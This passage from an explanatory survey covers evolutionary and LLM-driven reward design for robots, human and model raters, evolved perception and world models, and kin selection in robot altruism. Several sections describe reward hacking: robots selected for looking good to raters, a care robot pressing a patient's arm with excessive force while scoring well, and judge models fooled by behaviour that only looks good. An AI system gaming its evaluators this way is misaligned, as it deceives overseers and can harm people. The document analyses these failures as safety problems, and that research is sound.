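The crowd spent many of its votes rejecting hopeless robots, because random bodies and random mutations are usually bad. A search needs fewer votes if its variants are sensible to begin with. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, got sensible variants by having OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write reward functions as computer code. Their search works like this:

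1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, which shows what a reward could depend on. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. The program trains a simulated robot from scratch under each one.
3. A fitness function scores the trained robots, and the program keeps the reward function whose robot did best.
4. The program summarises how each part of that reward changed during training, which helps to show which parts the robot was learning from.
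5. GPT-4 reads the winning code and the summary, then writes 16 modified versions. It may change a number, change a formula or add a new part.
6. The search returns to step 2, for five rounds in all.

This method solves the optimal reward problem by using a language model to make the mutations. Each search trains 80 robots, and the team ran five searches per task. The resulting rewards beat those written by expert researchers on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of simulated robot. Two rounds of 16 reward functions did better than 32 first attempts, so the gain did not come only from the number of tries. On nine of the tasks, leaving out the training summaries lowered the average score by 28.6%.

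Somebody still had to write the fitness function in step 3. In a smaller test, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summaries with a person's written comments and taught a simulated humanoid to run. Twenty people then compared it with a humanoid trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the one trained on comments, which ran a bit slower but had a steadier and safer gait.

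### REvolve: raters supply the fitness

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) dropped the written fitness function in *REvolve*. They argue that anyone who could write a good one for a task like driving could probably have written a good reward function instead. They also object that Eureka keeps only the best reward function from each round, which can trap the search early. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions, divided into 13 groups. GPT-4 makes each new function by changing one part of a parent or combining the best parts of two parents. The new function stays if its fitness is at least the average of its group.

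Fitness comes from people who watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better behaviour or call a tie. They also tick boxes for what was good and what needs work, and GPT-4 reads these comments when it next modifies the reward function. The choices become fitness scores through the Elo system, which ranks chess players. Every reward function starts with a rating of 1500. If A and B have ratings σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score against B is

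E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(σ<sub>B</sub> − σ<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and its expected score. A reward function gains 16 points for beating another with the same rating. A reward function rated 1500 gains about 20 points for beating one rated 1600, which would have gained about 12 if it had won.

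Ten volunteers judged 20 pairs each in every generation, for a total of 1,400 judgements over seven generations. The tasks, all simulated, were driving a car without crashing, running as a humanoid and opening a door with a five-fingered hand. Hazra and colleagues compared REvolve with Eureka, with expert-written rewards, and with automatic versions of both searches that used a written fitness function and training statistics. New raters, who had taken no part in the search, then compared the best robots from each method:

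| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve with raters | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with raters | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Taken at face value, these ratings mean that people would prefer REvolve's robot to the one trained with the experts' reward about 74% of the time, and to the automatic version's robot 57% to 60% of the time. The automatic version achieved more than half of REvolve's lead over the experts without any raters, so the search contributed more to that lead than the human judgement did. The study used only two random seeds because training requires a lot of computation.

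*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a later comparison, also supports the population search. It gave six published methods the same amount of training, and the automatic version of REvolve did best on three of four sets of simulated tasks and second best on the fourth. Most of the 30 individual design choices the study tested made no clear difference.

### How many judgements a search needs

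Comparing two variants gives at most one bit of information. Sixteen variants can be ordered in 16! ways, and identifying the right order takes just over 44 bits, so a full ranking needs at least 45 comparisons. Finding only the best variant needs 15.

Those figures hold only if raters never make mistakes. If a rater picks the better behaviour 75% of the time, each answer carries only 0.19 bits, and a ranking takes at least five times as many comparisons. At 60%, which is about how often people would prefer REvolve's robots to the automatic version's, an answer carries 0.03 bits and the ranking takes more than 30 times as many. Separating good robots from slightly better ones therefore takes far more of raters' time than separating good robots from bad ones.

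REvolve could rely on human raters because it tested only 112 reward functions, with about 12 comparisons for each. If raters watched the two videos in each comparison at the same time, all 1,400 comparisons took about 14 hours of viewing. Training the cars took 16 graphics processors about 50 hours per generation, so computing was a tighter limit than human rating.

Most of the searches in earlier sections tested far more variants. Suppose a rater makes one comparison every 40 seconds for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, and each variant or trial needs just one comparison:

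| Search | Variants or trials | Time for one rater |
|---|---|---|
| REvolve's reward functions | 112 | 1¼ hours |
| Gupta and colleagues' bodies | 4,000 | 6 days |
| Singh and colleagues' rewards for opening boxes | 54,000 | 75 days |
| Lehman and colleagues' evolution strategy | 1 million | 5½ years |
| Lehman and colleagues' genetic algorithm | 62 million | 340 years |

People can supply the fitness for a search over a hundred plausible reward functions, but not for a search over network weights. Rejecting bad candidates before anyone sees them can save some of their time. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, filters candidates with simple rules, tests those that pass on proxies that take less compute than the full task, and fully trains only those that remain. But if thousands of good candidates are left, something other than a person has to judge them.

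### Models that stand in for the rater

The stand-in for a human judge can be a model trained on earlier judgements or a general-purpose model that watches the videos. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), a team mainly at Sony, used a general-purpose model for a racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They point out that human effort grows with every reward function tested, which defeats the purpose of automating the search. In their system, a vision-language model compares every pair of trained drivers and a person comments only on the winner, so the number of comments stays the same however many drivers there are.

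Their system also uses the judge's past rankings of driving clips to filter new reward functions before training. It drops the functions whose rankings of those clips agree least with the judge's. The resulting drivers were competitive with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent, which was trained with a reward function that experts had refined over a long period.

*MAPL* (2026) trains a reward model instead. A language model ranks the two walking behaviours in each pair separately on several criteria, and the reward model learns from those rankings. Robots trained on this reward alone did as well as or better than robots trained on expert-written rewards.

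### Reward search on physical robots

Eureka and REvolve both worked in simulation. *DrEureka* (2024) extended Eureka so that the language model also set how much to vary the simulator's physics, which prepares a robot for real conditions that differ slightly from the simulation. A four-legged robot trained this way could balance on a real yoga ball for minutes. *Text2Touch* (2025) generated 2,000 reward functions for handling an object by touch and transferred the resulting skill to a real robot hand.

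*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of judged behaviour on hardware. Its search targets a style of movement, such as a trot, and a video model describes what is wrong with each trained robot's movement. The search keeps a tree of every reward function it has tried, with these descriptions attached, so it can return to an earlier attempt when a change makes things worse. On three difficult gaits, the full system averaged 51% on a measure of leg coordination, compared with 11% without the tree and 2% without the tree or the video feedback.

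The team ran the trotting controller on a real Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, for seven or eight trials. The controller kept a steadier rhythm than both the manufacturer's controller and one trained on a hand-written reward, but the manufacturer's came closer to moving diagonal legs at the same moment. In simulation, people preferred the new method's robots to those of earlier methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the gait.

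Results from trials on the real robot can also guide the search. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes the controller's code without using a reward function. One humanoid controller succeeded 90% of the time in simulation but only 20% of the time on the real robot. The robot walked to a button but stopped its hand short of it. After four rounds of revision based on real trials, with ten trials for each candidate, the controller succeeded 90% of the time on the real robot too.

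An easier check is to run the reward code on recordings of a real robot under human control. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) did this for three handling tasks and measured how well each reward separated good recordings from bad ones, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Rewards written with the help of a learned model of cause and effect averaged 96.5%, while those a language model wrote without it averaged 53.9%. Plausible reward code can therefore be almost useless, and this check can reveal this before anyone trains a robot.

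### Scoring agents against changing norms

Judges can also score agents against written norms, which makes it easy to change what the search selects for. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* with a method called EvolutionaryAgent. Its agents are language models without bodies that act in a simulated society described in text, each with a written personality, career and outlook on life.

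The simulation runs from 2000 to 2050, and the norms change every decade, for example from prioritizing the environment to sharing the benefits of technology. Agents act, talk to one another and answer a questionnaire about the current norms. A second language model scores each agent's fitness from its answers and recorded actions, and writes feedback. The highest-scoring agents survive and have offspring, which inherit each trait from one parent or the other. A language model then rewrites some of those traits as mutations. The offspring replace the lowest-scoring agents, but the underlying model's weights never change.

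Li and colleagues compared the evolving population with ReAct and Reflexion, two methods in which a single agent improves through feedback. Both adapted within a decade, but their scores dropped whenever the norms changed, partly because the agents remembered the old norms. The evolving population's scores stayed fairly stable, since it usually included some agents that already suited the new norms. The population also did better as it grew larger.

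Much of the score depends on what agents say about the norms, and a language model can easily say the right thing. GPT-4 also wrote the questionnaires. Of the several models the team tested as judges, GPT-4 gave scores closest to those of human evaluators, but most of the experiments used the cheaper GPT-3.5. A population that follows whatever norms are present will also follow bad ones, and the team says regulators would need to monitor the direction in which the norms are changing.

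*Interactive Alignment* (2026) uses evolutionary game theory to study the related problem of whether a population of agents can keep to a constitution by policing itself. Its model favours agents that adjust both their help to people and their refusals to trade with other agents as the population changes.

### Selecting for what looks good to raters

A rater can judge only what the video shows. Suppose a clip shows the water robot tipping an opaque cup to somebody's lips. The clip looks the same if the cup is empty, and an empty cup is easier to carry because it can't spill, so selection will favour robots that bring empty cups. Adding more raters wouldn't solve this, because averaging cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, and raters who can't see into the cup all make the same mistake.

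In a simple model, each rating is the sum of a robot's true quality and a misleading impression, which are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the best-rated of 16 robots has an average rating of 2.5 but an average true quality of only 1.25. A perfect judge would pick a robot with an average true quality of 1.77. With 1,000 robots, the winner's average rating is about 4.6 and its average true quality about 2.3. Selection still improves the robots in this model, but the raters overestimate the winner more as the number of robots grows. The outcome is worse if looking good is easier to improve than being good, as it is with the empty cup.

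How well raters do depends on the task. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's own scores at 0.78 for simple arm tasks such as pressing a button, 0.36 for patient-care tasks and 0.26 for humanoid movement. Contact force is hard to see on video. In one care task, a robot that was supposed to scratch an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

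The study had only two raters, and a low correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores doesn't show which was wrong. The benchmark's main score was also high for the robot that crushed the arm. On the humanoid tasks, nine trained robots got more than 75% of the available score for walking or crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then got similar scores with scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place.

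The best defence of human judgement is that written scores also miss some failures. Another example comes from REvolve's driving results in a busier simulated town. A car trained on REvolve's best reward scored 0.68 on the written driving measure, close to the human driver's 0.75. But the car lasted only 135 steps on average, while the human completed all 1,000, a difference anyone watching would have noticed. Using both kinds of test seems sensible, because a force sensor and a human viewer are unlikely to miss the same things.

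Judges can also be given better evidence than video alone. *A Bird's-Eye View* recommends giving video models measurements such as speed when the task depends on them. In REvolve, the raters' choices select reward code, which a person can read. If the winning reward for scratching an itch has no term that limits force, a reader can notice the omission even if nobody saw the harm in the videos.

Models that stand in for raters can give unreliable scores too. In the tests by Sadikoglu and colleagues, a panel of video models gave one earlier method's trotting robot 3.94 out of 5, although its measured score for trotting was 0%. In the benchmark study, a video model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers found the problem only when they watched the clips themselves.

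Replacing human raters with a model also removes a protection that came from the shortage of human time. REvolve's raters saw the results of only 112 reward functions, so the search had few chances to find one that fooled them. A search can query a model millions of times, which gives it far more chances to find behaviour that only looks good. People should therefore check the winners of any search that used a model as its judge. New raters can catch mistakes that only the model or the first raters make, but not those that everyone makes.

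Matthews and Bongard hope that robots evolved by a diverse crowd, without a written objective, will be less likely to satisfy the letter of a command in a harmful way. Their experiment couldn't test this, because selection was so weak that the robots had little opportunity to exploit the voters.

Raters judge only behaviour, even when they see everything in the clip. To tell a water robot that seeks the table from one that seeks thirsty people, they would need clips of both robots in a building where the thirsty person is away from the table.

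## Evolving what the agent perceives and how it models the world

Raters and fitness functions score only behaviour, so selection can shape a robot's perception only through its effect on behaviour. Accurate senses usually lead to better behaviour, but selection will favour a distorted picture of the world if it leads to better choices.

### Useful distortions in a world of sixteen states

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, evolved agents in small worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. One rule determines which state an action leads to, and another gives each state a fitness of +1, 0 or −1. The agent receives the number of its current state as four binary digits, such as 1100 for state 12, but never receives information about fitness.

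The basic learning design is close to Ackley and Littman's. An action network learns from a fixed, evolved evaluator, called the motivation system, which scores each state the agent reaches from 0 to 1. Ackley and Littman's evaluator received the agent's health and energy directly as inputs, but here the motivation system had to evolve to favor the good ones among 16 arbitrary numbers.

Each population had 60 agents. In every generation, the learning agents went through all 16 states 100 or 500 times. Agents with higher average fitness tended to leave more offspring, which mostly inherited mutated copies of the weights their parents were born with. Batali and Grundy tried six agent designs in three worlds, with ten runs for each combination.

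Learning was reliably useful in only one world, small-world. After 200 generations there, agents of the basic design with 500 rounds of learning had an average fitness of 0.63, compared with 0.44 for similar agents that couldn't learn. In small-world it is fairly easy to recognise a good state and to predict where an action leads, but harder to find the best action directly. Evolution could solve the problem of recognising good states and leave prediction to learning. In the other two worlds, splitting the problem this way didn't make it easier.

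In small-world, states 0, 4, 8 and 12 are good, states 1, 5, 9 and 13 are harmful, and the other eight are neutral. After 200 generations, one agent's motivation system gave marks near 1 to the good states and low marks to the harmful ones, but also high marks to three neutral states, 2, 10 and 14. Its marks nearly fit the rule that even-numbered states are good and odd-numbered ones are bad, with state 6 as the only exception. An agent of a different design evolved almost identical marks.

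This rule correlates with true fitness at only about 0.7, but it works well. From state 12, two actions lead to the harmful state 13 and the other two to the neutral states 14 and 15. Because the agent overrated state 14, it learned to go there and avoided the harm. Overrating a few neutral states also kept the agent coming back to them, so it had fewer situations to learn about.

The first agent's marks had to be somewhat distorted, because its learning method treated every mark above 0.5 as good and every other mark as bad. The second agent learned from the exact marks and could have used 0.5 for neutral states, but its marks were distorted in the same way.

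A third design had a world model, a network that predicted which state each action would lead to. The motivation system scored each predicted state, and the agent usually picked the action with the highest score. The model learned from the states that actually followed, but its average error rose slightly over the generations while fitness improved.

One agent inherited a model that always set the first binary digit of its predictions to 1. This merged the 16 states into eight pairs, such as 1 with 9 and 4 with 12. Both states in a pair have the same fitness in small-world, so the agent could confuse them without losing fitness and had less to learn.

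Many of its predictions were wrong even allowing for this. Of the 16 that Batali and Grundy printed, four were for moves that led to state 4, which is good, and the model predicted state 8 each time. Five were for moves to a harmful state, and the model predicted state 9 for four of these. The motivation system rated state 8 far above state 9, so the agent tended to choose well. The model had partly shifted from predicting where an action leads to predicting whether the result is good.

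The researchers attribute this to the two networks evolving to suit each other. In early generations, every motivation system was poor, so an accurate model didn't help. A model did better if its errors happened to suit a bad motivation system, and later motivation systems adapted to these distorted models.

This is a warning for anyone who plans to check a robot by reading its world model, because an agent that behaves well may have a model that is wrong about what its actions do. The merging of states is a bigger concern. If fitness counts only drinks delivered, a water robot gains nothing by distinguishing a room with a sleeping person from an empty room, so evolution might merge the two, even though people would want the robot to be quiet when someone is asleep.

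When Batali and Grundy gave newborn agents random weights in the network that learning trains, agents of the second design couldn't inherit good habits. Their motivation systems evolved to track fitness more closely, but the agents did much worse.

### The argument that fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues argue that evolution has distorted human perception on a much larger scale. They compare it to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon helps someone open a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, give the argument a mathematical form:

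1. Natural selection depends only on payoff. A perception matters only through the choices it leads to.
2. Payoff depends on the animal, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the world. It often rises and then falls. Too little water kills an animal, and so does too much.
3. Two perceivers can have the same senses and know the same probabilities, but use them differently. The "Truth" perceiver finds the most probable cause of each sensation and considers only what that cause would pay. The "Fitness-only" perceiver averages the payoff over every possible cause.
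4. By definition, the Fitness-only perceiver picks the option with the highest expected payoff. The Truth perceiver can equal it but never beat it.
5. A strategy that earns less dies out. With n possible sensations, the Fitness-only perceiver strictly dominates with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), taken over all possible payoffs and starting probabilities. That is 50% for five sensations and 98% for 101.
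6. So evolution tunes the senses to payoff, and we have no reason to think that the world resembles what we perceive.

Their example has three foods and two sensations, which could be smells:

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Foods 1, 2 and 3 are worth 20, 4 and 3. Something with smell A is food 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. For smell B, the probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The Truth perceiver assumes each smell comes from its most likely food, so it takes A to be food 2 and B to be food 3, and eats A. But the average payoff is (20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5 for A and (20 + 4 + 3 × 3)/5 = 6.6 for B. The Fitness-only perceiver eats B, which has the higher average payoff because it is more likely to be the rare food worth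 20.

The Truth perceiver loses because it ignores its uncertainty. A perceiver that kept all the probabilities would also choose B, and it would have a more accurate picture of the world than one that settled on a single guess. The Fitness-only perceiver needs the same probabilities to work out its averages. The example shows that acting only on a best guess can lead to a worse choice, but not that accurate perception is a disadvantage, so step 6 doesn't follow.

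Evolution could avoid the need for probabilities by building in the two averages, 5 and 6.6. This would be a true interface, and Mark (2010) points out that hiding the world's complexity saves an animal time and energy. But built-in averages work only while payoffs stay the same. If food 1 goes bad and its payoff drops to 0, A is worth about 3.5 and B only 2.6. An animal that knows the probabilities can switch to A, while one with built-in averages keeps eating B.

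Prakash and colleagues say that changing payoffs make no difference, because both perceivers face the same payoffs at any given moment. That is true of a Fitness-only perceiver that recalculates its averages each time, but recalculating them requires an accurate idea of what might be in the environment.

The percentages in step 5 are also doubtful because the proof treats every pairing of the two perceivers' favourite options as equally likely. Both favourites depend on the same payoffs, so they would often coincide. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, a later paper from the same group, argues that payoffs almost never preserve the world's structure, such as the order of quantities from small to large. It weights all possible payoff functions equally and puts the burden of proof on anyone who prefers a different weighting. But most of these functions are jagged, so a slight increase in a pool's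 saltiness could raise or lower its payoff by any amount.

A critic quoted in *Objects of consciousness* argues that seeing the truth helps when a tiger is charging at you. Hoffman thinks that something in the world does trigger the perception of a big cat, but that it almost certainly doesn't resemble one. A robot's designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the robot's perception only has to keep the distinctions that people need it to make.

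### Many goals favour accurate perception

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when an agent uses the same senses to pursue several goals. Its example is a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. If the frog only laid eggs, it could see very fresh and very salty pools as the same. But if it also ate larvae that live in fresh pools, it would need to tell the two apart.

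A small calculation shows the conflict. The frog sees each of 11 pools, ordered from freshest to saltiest, as red or green. Laying eggs scores 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 across the pools, and feeding scores 20, 18, 16 and so on down to 0. The frog can always find both colours, and it picks the better one for its current goal.

| What the frog sees | Laying eggs | Feeding | Average |
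|---|---|---|---|
| Five middle pools green, the rest red | 17.6 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| Three freshest pools red, the rest green | 12.5 | 18.0 | 15.3 |

The first frog is better at laying eggs, but its colours are useless for feeding. The second frog does better overall if it feeds as often as it lays.

In the simulations, each agent's genotype assigned red or green to 11 amounts of a resource. A population of 1,000 agents made 100 choices each per generation. The agents knew which payoffs applied to each choice, but their colours were fixed for life. Those with higher total payoffs tended to leave more offspring, and each colour had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a child. Berke and colleagues counted perception as accurate if it preserved the order of the amounts, with all the reds on one side and all the greens on the other, as only about 1% of the possible colourings do.

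| Tasks | Simulations in which accurate perception won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5, chosen at random | 12% |
| 2,000, chosen at random | 97% |
| 2, almost identical | about 10% |
| 2, with payoffs that half overlap | 91% |
| 2, with payoffs that barely overlap | 100% |

Variety therefore mattered more than number. The payoffs in these simulations were also smooth, so similar amounts had similar value. Berke and colleagues defend this by arguing that perceiving the amount would be pointless if payoffs were jagged. This is a good answer to *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, which counts all possible payoff functions equally.

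The usual winner was "accurate" only by a modest standard, since it could only tell the lower half of the range from the upper half. The result also depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. Psychologists dispute whether human perception works that way, but a robot's designer can choose whether its perception does. If the network that processes camera images also receives the current instruction, it could evolve a different distortion for each task. The researchers add that an agent with more perceptual channels than tasks could devote a separate distorted channel to each task.

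A general-purpose robot is more like the frog with several goals than like Hoffman's perceivers. It uses the same cameras for many jobs, and people will give it new ones after evolution has finished, so it can't rely on built-in payoffs. But its perception will be accurate only if its tasks during evolution were as varied as the jobs it will do. A water robot evolved only to deliver drinks is like a frog that only lays eggs, even if its owners later ask it to look after children. A large vision network has many channels, so a handful of tasks probably won't be enough, and even a large number won't make evolution preserve a feature that none of them depends on.

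### Evolved attention

Another approach is to limit how much the agent can see and let evolution decide what gets through. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, evolved agents that act on only a few small patches of each video frame. The idea comes from inattentional blindness, in which people who are concentrating on one thing miss something else in plain sight. The agent processes each frame as follows:

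1. It cuts the frame into square patches and lists their pixel values in a matrix X, with one patch per row.
2. Two small evolved matrices, W<sub>k</sub> and W<sub>q</sub>, turn each patch into two short lists of numbers, a key and a query.
3. It compares every key with every query: A = softmax( (XW<sub>k</sub>)(XW<sub>q</sub>)<sup>T</sup> / √d ), where d is the number of values per patch. Softmax makes each row of A add up to 1, so a row works like one patch's votes for all the patches.
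4. It adds up the votes for each patch and keeps the K patches with the most.
5. A small controller receives information about those K patches only and chooses an action.

The sharp cut-off in step 4 is one reason to use evolution here instead of gradient training. The evolved matrices stay small however many patches there are, so the whole agent has fewer than 4,000 parameters. Earlier methods used at least a thousand times as many.

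In one task, the agent drove around a track seen from above. It averaged 914 points over 100 trials, above the 900 that counts as solving the task. In the other, based on the video game Doom, the agent had to dodge fireballs. It scored 1,125, where 750 counts as solving the task. The driving agent attended mostly to the edges of the road and to upcoming turns, and the Doom agent to fireballs and monsters. When Tang and colleagues changed irrelevant parts of the scene, their agents still coped, while conventional agents failed.

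Restricting an agent's attention too tightly can hurt its performance. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaced the square patches with image segments that roughly correspond to objects. On the Doom task, a version that could attend to ten segments scored 1,193, significantly more than the version limited to one. With only one segment, the controller probably had to track the other fireballs from memory, which would explain its lower score.

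A person can see which patches the agent uses, which is an advantage for safety. If a water robot's patches keep landing on tables instead of faces, something is wrong. But a patch on a face doesn't show how the robot interprets the face. The fitness function also determines what counts as irrelevant. If there were no toddlers in the training buildings, a toddler on the floor might never get enough votes for the robot to notice it.

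### World models that nobody trained to predict

A network trained to predict became less accurate in Batali and Grundy's simulations. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) found in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* that useful prediction can also appear in a network not trained to predict. They point out that brains must have acquired their models of the world this way, as a by-product of selection for survival.

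A method called observational dropout lets a reinforcement learning agent observe the real environment on only some time steps of its usual task. On the others, the agent has to act on the output of its own internal network. Training rewards success at the task and never directly compares the network's output with what really happened. But an agent does badly if this output drifts too far from reality, so the network learns to fill the gaps with something like a prediction. The resulting world model helped the agents learn the skills their tasks required.

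For the water robot, this would be like carrying a cup across a room with a camera that works one second in ten. The robot would have to keep track of the cup and anyone walking past, but could ignore the pictures on the wall. Its model could also be wrong about anything that doesn't affect deliveries, so a designer who wants a model people can rely on would have to check its predictions separately.

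### Evolved eyes

In *What if Eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) used evolution to design the sense organ along with the behaviour. The simulated animals start with a single light-sensing cell (project page, *Artificial Cambrian Intelligence*, 2025). Some genes control where the eyes are, and others control how they handle light (MIT, *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems*). Each animal has a limited number of pixels and learns its task during its lifetime by reinforcement learning.

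The tasks included finding a way through a maze and telling food from poison. Agents in the maze evolved simple eyes spread around the body, like an insect's compound eye, while agents that had to tell objects apart evolved sharp, camera-like eyes. Lenses also evolved. Without a lens, a wide opening gives a bright but blurred image, and a narrow one gives a sharp but dark image. A lens makes the image both bright and sharp. Eye sharpness and the amount of neural processing increased together, since a detailed image is of little use to an agent that can't process it.

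O'Grady reports in *Why have so many different eyes evolved?* that older simulations studied vision separately from the animal's other abilities, so this model provides stronger evidence that the task determines the eye. It is still simplified. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024), which uses a similar approach to study colour vision, treats such simulations as tests of hypotheses, not replays of history.

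A robot selected mainly for getting around quickly might evolve wide, coarse vision that works for avoiding walls but can't show whether someone is drinking or choking. Later learning can't recover detail that its sensors never captured. If sensors evolve, their training tasks should include the finest distinctions people will want the robot to make.

### Would an evolved world model contain human concepts?

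*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, whatever its design or training. This theorem is the best reason to expect evolved agents to have accurate models, but even an accurate model might not divide the world into the same categories as we do.

"World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability P of each possible next state. A goal in their theorem can have several steps, such as filling a cup, finding a person and handing the cup over. Suppose that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then an observer can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's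 choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the water robot might have to choose between spilling at most 10 of its next 50 cups and spilling more than 10. A competent robot goes for whichever it is more likely to achieve. By changing the cutoff of 10 and seeing where the robot's choice switches, the observer learns roughly how likely a spill is.

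For an event with a 50% chance, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle goals of 51 steps gives an estimate within 0.1 of the truth, and with 201 steps the estimate is within 0.05. But for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the error with 51 steps can be about 0.006, six times the probability itself. The theorem therefore allows a highly competent agent to be unaware that rare events, such as people choking on water, ever happen.

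Richens and colleagues also prove that agents pursuing only immediate results don't need a world model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the estimates became more accurate as agents learned to handle longer goals, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The original proof requires the agent to see the full state of its world, which no robot does, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observable worlds.

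The theorem doesn't show which categories the agent uses, because the observer supplies the list of states and gets back probabilities for that list. Richens and colleagues state that they recover the environment's true behaviour, not the agent's own "subjective world model". Two agents that make the same choices give the same result, even if they differ internally.

Suppose all that matters about a person is whether they are thirsty and whether they are awake. A robot might instead use "awake" and a category with no English name, "mixed", which applies when exactly one of the two is true:

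| Thirsty | Awake | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

"Awake" and "mixed" together identify all four cases, just as "thirsty" and "awake" do, so a robot can predict equally well with either pair. But the choice of pair can affect what the robot learns later. Suppose people teach it whom to serve, using only examples of people who are awake. The thirsty people in those examples are exactly the ones who aren't mixed, so a robot that uses "awake" and "mixed" may learn to serve anyone who isn't mixed. At night, it would leave water beside sleepers who aren't thirsty and ignore the ones who are.

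If Turner is right that a genotype can't refer to a learned concept, evolution can't fix this by encoding "thirsty" in it. But selection can make human categories more useful. In the simulations of *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, the agents' only task was to communicate, and perceiving the relevant features accurately gave them an advantage. Selecting robots for following spoken instructions in many situations should favour categories that match our words. Matthews and Bongard's crowd experiment was an early attempt at this and produced only weak signs of such a match, but its selection was also weak.

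Checking for a concept is difficult too. Reversing a sensor and seeing whether the agent re-adapts may show that it has a flexible model, but not which categories the model uses. Researchers can also train a small program, called a probe, to detect a concept in the network's activity. Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, the probe or both. A probe that can combine "awake" with "mixed" will detect thirst perfectly in a robot that never uses that category. A more direct test is to teach the robot something new about thirsty people while everyone is awake, then see whom it serves at night.

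## Selecting for cooperation and care

Helping usually lowers the helper's own score, so a search that keeps the highest scorers will eliminate helpers unless they or their copies receive some of the benefit.

Floreano and Keller distinguish cooperation, which raises the fitness of both the helper and the recipient, from altruism, which lowers the helper's own fitness. Cooperation evolves fairly easily. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes groups of small robots that earned fitness by pushing tokens to a nest. When every token was too heavy for one robot, the robots evolved to push together. When there were also light tokens, which a robot could push alone for its own benefit, unrelated robots evolved to push those, while related robots worked together on the heavy tokens even though this lowered their own fitness.

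### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when altruism spreads. The condition is

rb > c

Here c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene variants. It is 0 for strangers, 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for clones.

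Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. The gene variant that causes the help loses one copy through the helper. If relatedness is 0.5, the variant gains 1.5 copies on average through the recipient, for a net gain of 0.5, and it spreads. If relatedness is 0, the recipient's gain doesn't favor this variant over others, so the variant has a net loss of 1 and dies out. It breaks even at a relatedness of one third.

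Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found that birds that help raise other birds' young are less likely to survive. But the losses and gains from helping are hard to measure in the wild, so few studies have tested the rule quantitatively.

### A test on 500 populations of robots

In a simulation, the experimenter can set how much a robot loses by helping others and how much they gain. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, put groups of eight simulated robots in an arena with eight food items. A robot earned fitness by pushing food to a white wall. Its neural network had 33 connections, each encoded by one gene, and three outputs. Two outputs drove the wheels. The third determined whether the robot kept the reward for its food, worth c, or gave it up so that the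 other seven robots split a reward of b.

The experimenters set relatedness by cloning. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, two robots picked at random are clones of each other 75% of the time, so relatedness is 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and evolved 20 populations for each combination. Every population had 200 groups and ran for 500 generations.

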